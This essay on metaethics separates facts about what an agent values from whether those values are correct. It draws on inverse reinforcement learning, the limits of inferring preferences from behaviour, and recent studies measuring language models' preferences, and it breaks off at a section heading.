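# Facts about what an agent values and the correctness of those values

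## Two claims that are both called objective

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are about and whether any of them are true. Much of the debate is over whether morality is objective, but people use "objective" for two different claims. Sometimes they mean that it is a fact that an agent values something. For example, if a man called Alonzo has a strong distaste for murder, anyone who denied that he does would be mistaken. At other times they mean that something is worth valuing or opposing, whatever anyone feels about it. Murder would then be immoral even if Alonzo and everyone else approved of it. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because an agent can value something that isn't objectively worth valuing.

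People confuse these two claims, often by taking a position that lies somewhere between them. A person may think that different intelligent creatures have different moralities and still call each morality objective, because an investigator could find out what each creature values and which actions are correct for it given those values. That may all be true, but it leaves open whether any of the creatures values the right things, and a listener who hears "objective morality" will usually assume the speaker has answered that question. The confusion matters in the old dispute over moral realism, which is roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. It has also come to matter to people who work on artificial intelligence, who want to know both what an AI system values and what it ought to value.

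### Agents, values and the two definitions

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a dog, a company, or perhaps a computer program. To value something is at least to prefer it to the alternatives or to be disposed to pursue or protect it. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing also requires something more, such as a feeling or a belief that the thing is good, but the difference between Alonzo's distaste and the immorality of murder holds on any of their accounts.

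Agents value some things for their own sake (final values, which many writers call "terminal") and others only as means (instrumental values). *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on how people plan, gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys so they can drive to the supermarket. They then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and they no longer have a reason to make the trip or take the keys. The shopper valued the keys instrumentally, and the final value was the chocolate or, more likely, the pleasure of eating it.

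Mistakes about instrumental values are ordinary mistakes about how the world works. A shopper who missed the news would be wrong to think the keys worth picking up, and we can explain why without a theory of objective value. It is much harder to say whether a shopper who knew all the facts could be wrong to want chocolate. When people argue over whether there are correct values, they are arguing about final values. An agent may have several final values and trade them off against each other.

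Descriptive objectivity means that an agent values a given thing as a matter of fact, whatever observers think. Normative objectivity means that a thing is worth valuing, whether or not any agent values it.

One might try to remove the difference by replacing every expression of taste with a matching statement of fact. When Alonzo eats spinach and says "yum," a bystander can report that Alonzo likes spinach, and that report is as factual as anything in a botany textbook. If every subjective remark can be replaced this way, it might then seem unnecessary to worry about whether values are objective.

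Replacing "spinach is delicious" with a report of someone's tastes loses nothing, because hardly anyone thinks that spinach is delicious independently of how it tastes to the people who eat it. Replacing "murder is immoral" with a report of someone's distaste loses a great deal. Suppose that a head injury leaves Alonzo indifferent to killing. "Alonzo has a strong distaste for murder" is now false, but the injury doesn't change whether "Murder is immoral" is true, as most people mean it. Someone who thinks that nothing is immoral can also accept every report about Alonzo's distaste. The two sentences differ even on the simplest theory that treats moral remarks as remarks about attitudes, because on that theory, when Alonzo's neighbour calls murder immoral, she is reporting her own attitude rather than his.

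Henry Sidgwick drew this contrast in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He separated explaining why people act and judge as they do from working out which conduct is right and which of their conflicting judgments are valid. His version of the contrast appears in the discussion under the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *science and morality* (2010), a blog post on whether science can settle moral questions. The writer there invites a doubtful reader to try, and grants that Hume, Sidgwick, Parfit and he himself may be wrong.

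A fact about what somebody values is relational, since it links an agent to a thing, and some people suspect that this makes it objective only in a lesser sense. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2012) answers this well by supposing that a rogue planet passes through the solar system and throws the Earth into a new orbit, some 200 million kilometres from the sun. The relation between the Earth and the sun would change, but the new distance would still be an objective fact that astronomers could measure. A claim can therefore be scientifically respectable without describing an intrinsic property.

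That seems right, and it is all that descriptive objectivity needs. But the blog also holds that moral claims can be objectively true in this same relational way, without being about "objective value" in the ethicist's sense, because they are mainly about relations involving desires that people can reshape (a theory it calls desirism). The orbit example shows that relational claims can be true, but not that "murder is immoral" is a relational claim about desires. That is a claim about ethics, and it needs a separate argument.

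### The trouble with "mind-independent"

People most often define "objective" as "mind-independent", but that definition works poorly here because it gives the wrong answer in two cases.

Alonzo's distaste for murder could not exist without his mind, so by this definition the fact that he has it is not objective. The same would be true of every fact in psychology. For example, people forget most of a list of nonsense syllables within days. That would not be true in a universe without minds, but nobody concludes that it is a matter of opinion. People are using "objective" here in a weaker and more sensible way, to mean that something is true whatever an observer thinks of it.

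The definition also rules out some moral realists. Ben Stowell (2025), in *Objectivity vs Subjectivity*, quotes the philosopher Sharon Rawlette, who avoids the term "mind-independence" for this reason in her book *The Feeling of Value*. She thinks the most plausible form of realism rests on the intrinsic value and disvalue of certain kinds of experience. If the badness of agony lies in how it feels, then a world without minds contains nothing bad, and moral facts depend on minds. But they need not depend on anyone's judgment, since agony would be bad even if everyone, including the sufferer, held a theory on which it was fine. Rawlette therefore separates mind-dependence from judgment-dependence.

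She also reports the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare's complaint that "objective" and "subjective" have brought "nothing but confusion" into his subject and have never had a clear meaning. This is too pessimistic, because the words have several fairly clear meanings, and most of the confusion comes from switching between them partway through an argument.

One such mistake is to confuse how people find something out with what makes it true. An investigator has to study Alonzo's mind to learn what he values, but that alone doesn't make the result subjective. A person could also learn whether electrons repel each other by studying the mind of a competent physicist, and the electrons would go on repelling each other if she later changed her opinion. Whether a claim is subjective depends on what makes it true, which is the behaviour of electrons in the one case and Alonzo's attitude in the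 other.

The philosopher John Searle drew the standard distinction between two senses of "objective" in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). The ontological sense applies to how a thing exists, and the epistemic sense applies to judgments. Pains are ontologically subjective because they exist only when someone feels them, while mountains are ontologically objective because they exist whether or not anyone experiences them. A judgment is epistemically objective when its truth does not depend on the attitudes of the people who make or hear it. The judgment that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is epistemically objective, but Searle considers the judgment that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens epistemically subjective.

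The two distinctions are independent. A patient who reports a pain in her lower back makes an epistemically objective claim about something ontologically subjective. She either has the pain or does not, whatever her doctor thinks. Alonzo's distaste for murder likewise exists only as an attitude of his, but there is a fact about whether he has it.

Searle's terms are enough to classify the claim about Alonzo, but not "murder is immoral". A realist will class that claim with the judgment about Rembrandt's address, others will class it with the judgment about Rubens, and Searle's terms don't show which classification is right.

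"Epistemic" can also refer to how good the evidence is, and this sense causes another confusion. 1000-Word Philosophy's *That’s Subjective* (2025), an introductory entry by Nathan Nobis, suggests that people who call an ethical question subjective sometimes mean only that the evidence is weak and that several answers are reasonable. This would explain why people use the word so often about complicated issues and so seldom about school shootings. Lance Bush, who studies how people without training in philosophy answer questions about metaethics, criticised other parts of the entry but agreed with this one. In an exchange reproduced in Nobis's *Comments on Lance Bush's "A Critique of Nathan Nobis's Subjectivism Entry"*, Bush reports that participants frequently mix epistemic and metaphysical considerations when they explain their answers. Nobis replies that any philosophy teacher who listens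 to students already knows this.

With both kinds of claim, people can mistake uncertainty about the answer for proof that there is none. If Alonzo is secretive and his friends cannot tell what he cares about, they lack evidence, but it does not follow that he cares about nothing in particular. Likewise, when people are unsure about a hard moral question, it may have an answer that nobody has found yet, or it may have none.

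### Stance-independence

Philosophers debating moral realism now tend to speak of stance-independence. A claim is stance-independent if it is true regardless of anyone's attitudes toward what it is about. For example, if the wrongness of torture is stance-independent, torture would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

For that to be so, "torture is wrong" must at least be able to be true. *debate morality is objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that at least many moral sentences express propositions, and that it is counterintuitive to say "torture is wrong" is neither true nor false. Even if the post is right, the sentence might still be true merely because of how the speaker, or the speaker's society, feels about torture. Realists must also claim that its truth does not depend on those feelings.

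Applying the definition requires identifying "the matter judged". When an observer judges that Alonzo has a distaste for murder, the matter judged is Alonzo's state of mind. He has the distaste even if observers doubt it or wish he did not. He may even sincerely deny it himself, since people's stated values often only approximate their real ones. The claim about Alonzo is therefore stance-independent. When someone judges that murder is immoral, the matter judged is murder, and the question is whether the judgment would stay true if Alonzo and everyone else changed their attitudes to murder.

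So a realist can call both claims objective in the same sense, though one is about what an agent values and the other is about whether those values are correct. A better definition of "objective" will therefore not clear up the confusion on its own. A speaker can define the term correctly, show that claims about what people value meet the definition, and still have shown nothing about which values are worth having.

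Applying to everyone does not make a moral law objective either. Divine command theory, which holds that actions are right because God commands them, gives everybody the same law, but that law depends on the will of one being. Philosophers sometimes call the theory theological subjectivism for this reason. Nor does the fact that a desire is innate show that its object is worth wanting. One popular argument for a science of morality is that evolution fixed certain desires in human beings before they learned anything, so those desires exist independently of opinion and researchers can study them. If so, there are objective facts about what humans value, possibly about what all humans value. But a taste for sugar probably has the same evolutionary history, and that does not show that sugar is worth wanting.

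### How the two claims vary

Whether an agent has definite values is a separate question from whether any values are correct. Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other.

An agent can lack definite values, though people tend to assume that there is always something it "really" wants. For example, a foundation's three trustees might decide by majority vote what to support for its own sake. The first ranks the relief of pain above knowledge and knowledge above natural beauty. The second ranks knowledge first, then beauty, then the relief of pain. The third ranks beauty first, then the relief of pain, then knowledge. By two votes to one, the foundation prefers relieving pain to knowledge, knowledge to beauty, and beauty to relieving pain. These preferences run in a circle, so the foundation as a body has no ranking, even though each trustee has a clear one.

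| | There are correct values on the matter | There are no correct values on the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's values are definite** | Alonzo has a settled distaste for murder, and murder really is immoral. | Alonzo has a settled liking for spinach, and there is no fact about whether spinach is worth liking. |
| **The agent's values are indefinite** | The foundation's votes run in a circle, and relieving pain really is the most worthwhile of the three aims. | A diner takes tea or coffee according to which the waiter mentions first, and neither drink is the one worth wanting. |

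The left-hand column assumes that some values are correct, which many philosophers deny. *What is Metaethics?* explains that error theorists and non-cognitivists think there are no moral facts. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are false, while non-cognitivists hold that they don't state facts at all. Both groups would move murder and the relief of pain into the right-hand column, but they would have no reason to move anything from one row to another, because Alonzo's distaste would be just as settled and the foundation's votes would still form the same cycle. A realist who came to believe that murder was permissible would not have to change her description of Alonzo either.

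The table's rows and columns are "independent" in the sense that finding out which row an agent belongs in does not, by itself, reveal the column. This need not mean that both could have been different. Alonzo's feelings could easily have been different, but many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discussion puts the idea in terms of supervenience: if certain natural properties make an action right in this world, those same properties must make actions right in every possible world. If that is so, killing in just the circumstances that make it wrong here is wrong in every possible world. Some ethical theories do link the rows to the columns, by holding that what agents value, perhaps after better information and more reflection, is what makes things valuable, but that claim needs an argument.

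The row can also be hard to find. The foundation voted for pain relief over knowledge, but for beauty over pain relief. Two people who each looked at only one of these votes would disagree about whether the foundation puts pain relief first. If they compared notes, they would have to decide whether they were still missing evidence about what it values or whether there was nothing more to find.

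## How it is established which values an agent holds

A foundation that decides by majority vote has no preferences apart from its votes, so its votes settle what it values. It is less clear what would settle the question for a person. "Ines values smoking" might be true because of what Ines says, what she is disposed to choose, what her internal states represent, or what she would endorse on reflection. These usually match, so people rarely have to say which they mean.

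### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose that Ines, a smoker, sincerely tells her doctor and her husband that she would rather be a non-smoker. But every morning she buys twenty cigarettes from a shop that also sells nicotine gum, and by night she has smoked them all. Neuroscientists who could read her brain well enough might find a strong craving for nicotine and a long-standing aim of living to see her grandchildren grow up, but nothing that ranks one above the other. And if she spent a quiet month considering all the medical evidence, she might decide that she wants one cigarette a day, after dinner.

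Her statements therefore point to no cigarettes, her choices to twenty, her brain to two unranked aims, and her considered judgment to one. Each of these four sources could plausibly be what makes it true that she values something, but each has a known weakness.

A person's statements about her values can cover outcomes she never gets to choose between, such as what happens to her family after her death. But people sometimes lie about what they value, and they misjudge themselves even when they are sincere. *Normative assumptions*, a post on how a machine might learn what people want, describes both problems with asking them.

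Economists have traditionally preferred to look at people's choices, and they call the preferences these imply "revealed preferences". People give something up when they choose, which makes choices harder to fake. But people often fail at what they are trying to do, and their choices conflict. For example, Ines might ask her husband on Sunday night to hide her bank card so that she can't buy cigarettes, then ask for it back on Monday morning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges three assumptions that researchers make when they infer preferences from behaviour like this: that people roughly maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), that a single numerical function can represent what people prefer, and that preferences adequately represent values. The paper argues for accounts that allow for people's limited ability to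 reason, values they can't weigh on one scale, and preferences they construct as they go along.

One could instead look inside the agent. *Learning human preferences*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent, which is enough to predict its behaviour in any circumstances, from white-box knowledge of its internal mechanism. White-box knowledge could show that Ines buys cigarettes because of a craving and not because she has weighed up the risks. But brain states aren't labelled as values, so somebody has to interpret them. A brain can also represent a thing as desirable to someone else, as when a confectioner plans his window display.

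Reflection corrects for ignorance and haste, but the result may depend on how Ines reflects. A month with a different adviser might have led her to give up altogether.

None of this makes what Ines values a matter of opinion. "Ines values smoking" is unclear until the speaker chooses one of these meanings, but then it can be as factual as the claim about Alonzo's distaste for murder. This may be true even if the chosen meaning is what she would decide after a month of reflection under given conditions, and that month of reflection never takes place.

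Many people would say that Ines really wants to quit. They may have good evidence for this, such as her regret after each packet, but they may also say it because they think she ought to quit. Huckleberry Finn thinks it wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helps him anyway, and readers tend to judge what he really values by his conduct rather than by what he tells himself. People who make both judgments trust Ines's words over her conduct but do the reverse with Huck, and in each case they credit the person with the value they approve of. There may be better reasons for both judgments. But observers who choose which evidence to trust by whether they like the conclusion are letting their view of what is worth valuing influence their description of what someone values.

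### Working backwards from behaviour

Most formal work on inferring values starts from choices. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training software, programmers supply a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the program learns to act so that its total reward is high. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or its policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The input usually also includes a description of the agent's environment, and the inferred reward function is supposed to explain what the agent does.

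How much the accuracy of an inferred reward function matters depends on its use. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert can use any reward function that produces good imitation, but someone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve needs the right one.

The right reward function is hard to single out. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour. One of them gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes every action optimal. On this hypothesis, Ines cares about nothing, and walking to the shop for cigarettes is as good as anything else she could do.

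Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions on which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since all behaviours do equally well on it. But the programmers chose this preference for large margins themselves rather than learning it from watching the agent.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling all of them, doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. Other ambiguities concern what the agent values in itself. Suppose that one reward function captures Ines's aims exactly, and that another is the same except that it adds a point whenever she enters the kitchen and subtracts one whenever she leaves. If she begins and ends each day in bed, the extra points cancel out and the same behaviour is best under both functions. Skalse recounts a 1999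 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adjustments of this kind, called "potential shaping", don't change which behaviour is best. So an observer could watch Ines for years without learning whether she values entering the kitchen in itself, and dislikes leaving it equally, or only goes in for the coffee.

More varied observations can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, accept that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They consider agents that act as if they got a small bonus for varying their choices. An observer can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by seeing it pursue the same rewards under two different discount rates (how steeply it marks down later rewards) or in environments that differ enough.

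An agent's behaviour can sometimes reveal what it is after, if the observer already knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions.

### A choice made 80% of the time

A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that someone repeatedly offers Ines a cigarette (option 1) or a piece of nicotine gum (option 2), and that she takes the cigarette in 80% of trials. An agent that always did what it valued most would never vary, so the observer needs a rule that allows for noise. A common one is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing option 1 is

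P(1) = e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two options, and β measures how rational the agent is. The agent nearly always takes the better option when β is large and positive, chooses at random when β is zero, and tends to take the worse option when β is negative.

Dividing the probability of option 1 by that of option 2 gives e^(β(R₁ − R₂)). In this case the ratio is 0.8/0.2, which is 4, and taking logarithms gives

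β × (R₁ − R₂) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The data fix this product and leave open how it divides into rationality and reward.

| Assumed rationality (β) | Reward of cigarette minus reward of gum | What Ines prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | The cigarette |
| 2 | 0.69 | The cigarette, by half as much |
| −1 | −1.39 | The gum |

A million more trials would measure the 80% more precisely but would not separate the two factors. Adding options helps only a little. If Ines also takes the gum over a short walk in 60% of trials, then β times the difference in reward between gum and walk is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap between cigarette and gum is then about 3.4 times the gap between gum and walk, whatever β is, as long as it is the same in both choices. But her ranking could still be cigarette, gum, walk or the reverse.

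The difference between the first two rows of the table hardly matters if Ines is the only agent under study, since units of reward are arbitrary. It matters when an observer compares people or occasions. Suppose she takes the cigarette 95% of the time in the evenings. The product is then ln 19, or about 2.94, a little over twice its morning value. Either she wants the cigarette about twice as much in the evening, or she acts on what she wants about twice as consistently.

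The last row is more troubling because it reverses what she wants, which means she systematically chooses the worse option. Ines describes her own smoking in roughly this way. That she catches her trains and doesn't burn her toast suggests she isn't that irrational in general, but only if we assume that she wants to catch the trains and dislikes burnt toast. That assumption is surely right, but the 80% didn't establish it, and a record of her trains and toast wouldn't either. An observer who reversed all her preferences together, and also the sign of β, would predict the same behaviour.

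### Planners, rewards and simplicity

People forget things, misjudge risks and put off unpleasant tasks, and a single number like β can't describe all these departures from perfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore replaced β with a more general object called a planner. A planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce her actual policy.

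Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the known policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no hypothesis about what a person wants. Cao and colleagues' remedy of watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

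Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. The more surprising part of the paper is an argument that this doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They then construct three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour that are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Applied to Ines, they are:

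- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
- At each moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and she always fails.

Anyone with a program that reproduces Ines's behaviour can turn it into one of these explanations with a few more lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. If a sensible explanation is that Ines loves her grandchildren and acts on that fairly well, its mirror image is that she hates them and acts on that very badly. A preference for simplicity that treats small differences in length as ties gives no reason to pick one over the other.

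Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record exactly how Ines is biased. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of such an effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order. The absurd accounts contain none of this detail. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

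That step is the weakest part of the case. Showing that the sensible account is complicated does not show that it is more complicated than its rivals. Ines's behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by giving her roughly the goals and biases that her friends would give her. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because each starts from a program for her behaviour and adds something. Nobody has ruled this out. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the sensible account also measures how far each of her choices falls short of her aims, and that this is a great deal of extra information, which must make the account more complicated. But if there is a simple way to derive that measure from her behaviour, the information adds almost no complexity. People have looked for such a method for a long time without finding one, which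 is some evidence that it doesn't exist.

Another reply is that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics, where Occam's razor seems to work well. Physicists explain events by laws together with initial conditions, and one could construct absurd pairs there too, such as an empty universe with a "law" that lists everything that subsequently happens. I don't think the parallel fully works. A physicist's main task is to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up the observer can already make such predictions about Ines but still doesn't know what she wants. But physicists also want to know what would have happened if the universe had begun differently, and for that they need to separate the laws from the initial conditions, much as the observer has to separate the planner from the reward.

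Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its mirror image would be only a few symbols longer. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages can change lengths by far more than that. It would be odd if Ines's feelings about her grandchildren depended on such a small difference. So I think they have shown that unlimited data about behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants, and have given good reason to doubt that also considering simplicity would settle it, but they have not proved that it can't.

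### Looking inside, and borrowing assumptions that people share

The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether an observer could do better by looking at what produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money, and call because her cards make her the likely winner. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the winning pair. The two motives rank the outcomes of this hand in opposite order, but both lead her to call.

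If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. The code appears to settle what she wants, but only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" actually tracks the chance of winning. If Alice is human, there are no variable names, and an investigator would have to work out which patterns in her brain stand for which things. Knowing how an agent works inside can therefore rule out hypotheses that behaviour leaves open, but it still requires interpretation.

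In ordinary life, we would watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding, and if she folds whenever she is sure to lose, we would conclude that she wants the money. That inference is sensible, but it relies on assumptions about how people pursue money and love. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong observes that an agent could want love and still act in every situation as a money-lover would, though it wouldn't be human by our usual standards. He concludes that inferring values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already make similar assumptions about each other and researchers can try to extract them.

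The most useful reply to the theorem may be to accept that an observer has to assume something, and ask how good the assumptions have to be. Skalse's thesis has the fullest mathematical treatment of that question. It covers three standard models of how reward leads to behaviour: perfectly optimal choice, softmax choice, and choice with a bonus for variety. For each, Skalse works out exactly which reward functions an observer could not tell apart, and how far real behaviour may depart from the model before the observer infers the wrong reward.

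Real behaviour departs from these assumptions. Most of this research assumes, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas psychologists find that they are disproportionately drawn to what they can have right away. An observer who ignores this will conclude from Ines's mornings at the shop that she cares less about her health than she does. The observer may also be wrong about what she could have chosen. If the shop had sold out of gum, her buying cigarettes is little evidence about whether she prefers them to gum. Skalse reports earlier findings that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for the inference, and that errors in the model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, though these shrink as the model improves. A model with no errors is unlikely, since a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would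 answer many of the main questions in psychology.

### What "normative assumptions" are about

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer has to add "normative assumptions". They describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's principle that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra premises. In their version, the "is" is the person's behaviour and the "ought" is her reward function.

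This wording misleadingly suggests that the observer needs a theory of what is worth wanting. The reward function is meant to represent what Ines wants, which is also a matter of fact. Their theorem resembles Hume's principle in that both concern premises that don't entail a conclusion without further assumptions. But their theorem concerns the gap between facts about what someone does and facts about what she values, whereas Hume's principle concerns the gap between facts of any kind and claims about what ought to be.

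By their definition, normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, uses the term for anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs of planner and reward function. One such assumption is that when people say they regret a choice, the choice probably went against what they wanted. If a murderer regrets having let a victim escape, someone who accepts this assumption can infer that he wanted to kill, without having to think that killing was worth wanting.

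Calling a choice a mistake is still an evaluation. It means that the choice served the person's own aims badly, and judging this requires a standard of good planning. But that standard concerns how well an agent pursues its aims, and it applies equally to a surgeon and a poisoner. Ines's husband and a tobacco executive could agree on every normative assumption, infer the same reward function for her, and still disagree about whether she should smoke.

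### Asking language models what they prefer

A language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a piece of writing, and chat assistants are language models with further training. Anyone who wants to know what such a system values can look in the same four places as with Ines. Researchers have mostly begun with its answers, which they can easily collect by the thousand.

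In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues investigated whether language models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. For many pairs of outcomes, they asked a model which it preferred, then checked whether a single utility function, the counterpart of a reward function, could account for the answers. Their material contains 510 outcomes in 30 categories, according to *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which reuses it, so there are almost 130,000 possible pairs. If a model picked at random, it would often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no utility function would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

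The newest measurements support this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven recent models and outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The researchers fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict held-back choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest accuracy for any of the 28 combinations of model and subject was 88.9%. Average accuracy was highest for religion (98.6%) and lowest for policy (92.1%).

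It is reasonable to conclude that these models' answers to this kind of question form a fairly definite ranking, but that doesn't show that the ranking guides anything else they do. If a model's preference for an outcome works as an incentive, the model should do more to bring that outcome about when it can. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". A model with such a gap resembles Ines, whose statements about smoking are also consistent.

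*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tries to measure something closer to behaviour by having models choose between pairs of real-world tasks. Using new material and a wider range of models, the researchers again found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences, so the pattern doesn't depend on asking models for their opinions about described outcomes. Other work from 2026 that the paper summarises is more mixed. One group found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. Another found that different models report nearly identical values, far more alike than people's are, but often behave significantly differently from what they report.

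Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a revealed preference in a language model. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to bare questions with their answers to "contextualized" versions, and treated the answers to the contextualized versions as revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that this was not a test of revealed preferences. The objection seems fair to me, since an answer about what the model would do in a detailed story is still only a statement. Anthropic reports revealed preferences in some of the system cards it publishes with its Claude models, but only for those models.

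### Preferences that belong to the question

A model may choose consistently for reasons other than a preference for the outcome. If it has to answer "A" or "B" and answers "A" in 80% of trials, it may prefer the outcome labelled A, or it may favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's choice probabilities must meet before researchers can treat them as stable preferences. One is that two labels for the same alternative should get the same probability. A researcher can test this by putting the same outcome under both letters. If the model still answers "A" 80% of the time, the original result is not evidence of what it prefers. According to the paper, such conditions don't follow automatically from how language models work, so researchers have to test for them.

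The arithmetic of Ines's choices also applies to a language model, which gives each possible next word or word fragment a score and then picks one by a softmax rule. The operator controls a setting called temperature, which corresponds to 1/β. If the scores for "A" and "B" differ by 1.39, the model will choose "A" over "B" 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 67% of the time at temperature 2, and about 94% of the time at temperature 0.5. An observer who knows the temperature can recover the exact difference in scores from these percentages, which nobody can do with Ines. The scores measure how strongly the model is inclined to produce a word, but whether they also measure how much it values what the word refers to is again the question about planners and rewards.

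In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that a model's cultural alignment belongs to the model and doesn't come from the design of the test, which they call stability; that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others; and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The results were unstable when they changed how they presented the questions, and they concluded that survey-based methods have significant limitations.

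This result is compatible with the 94.4% figure because the two tests measure different things. Predicting held-back choices shows that a model is consistent across many questions of the same form, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the form. A model could pass the first test easily and fail the second, in which case it would have a definite ranking for each form of question but no single ranking that holds across forms. Anyone who says that the model values X should therefore specify the form of question or show that the form makes no difference.

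*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with the known values of people in different countries. The models' answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. A model that answers this way might have moderate values, or it might have no view and be giving the safest answer, and we can't tell which from the survey scores alone.

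In such studies, "alignment" is a descriptive measure of how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given country. If most people in that country approve of beating children, a well-aligned model will approve of it too, and its high score will not show whether that approval is right.

### Coherent values and correct values

A standard of what is better can also enter a test of coherence unintentionally. *Incoherent Values?* takes outcomes from the original 510 and builds graded versions of each, ordered from least to most choice-worthy. This is a sensible way to test whether a model responds to how much of something is at stake, but the order depends on a judgment about which versions are more choice-worthy. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the versions, and the researchers then audited them. An agent that reliably preferred the opposite order would still have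 coherent values. A test that marked it down would be measuring agreement with the people who set the order as well as consistency.

Coherence in the strict sense does not depend on which outcomes an agent prefers. Reversing the sign of every number in any of the 28 utility functions that predicted models' choices so well gives the utility function of an imaginary model that prefers whatever the real one rejects. Its choices would be just as predictable and its preferences just as free of cycles. If the real model ranks the relief of suffering above its continuation, the imaginary one ranks them the other way round, and both get the same score for coherence although at most one of them is right about suffering.

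If correct values exist and form a ranking, an agent with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) must be wrong about at least one of them. Finding that a model's preferences are circular could therefore count against its values, at least for someone who already accepts that condition. Finding that its preferences are coherent would remove this objection but would not support the model's particular ranking.

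Mazeika and colleagues distinguish the values an AI system has from the values it should have, and they warn against putting off the question of which it should have. Their measurements can inform that discussion, because people can't object to a model's values until they know what the values are. Suppose a model consistently ranks saving a life in one country above saving a life in another. Researchers can establish this by asking enough questions in enough different ways, and people should accept the finding whether they find the ranking admirable or appalling. Calling the ranking a bias also requires the premise that the two lives matter equally. Almost everyone reading the result will accept that premise, and I think they are right to, but it doesn't come from the model's answers.

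## What it means for an action to be correct for an agent

An action is correct for an agent when it is the best of the available options by that agent's own values, given what is known. Suppose Ines buys cigarettes at the shop in the mornings but cares far more about seeing her grandchildren grow up than about smoking. Then buying nicotine gum is the better choice by her own values, and she makes a mistake whenever she buys cigarettes.

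### Judging by a standard

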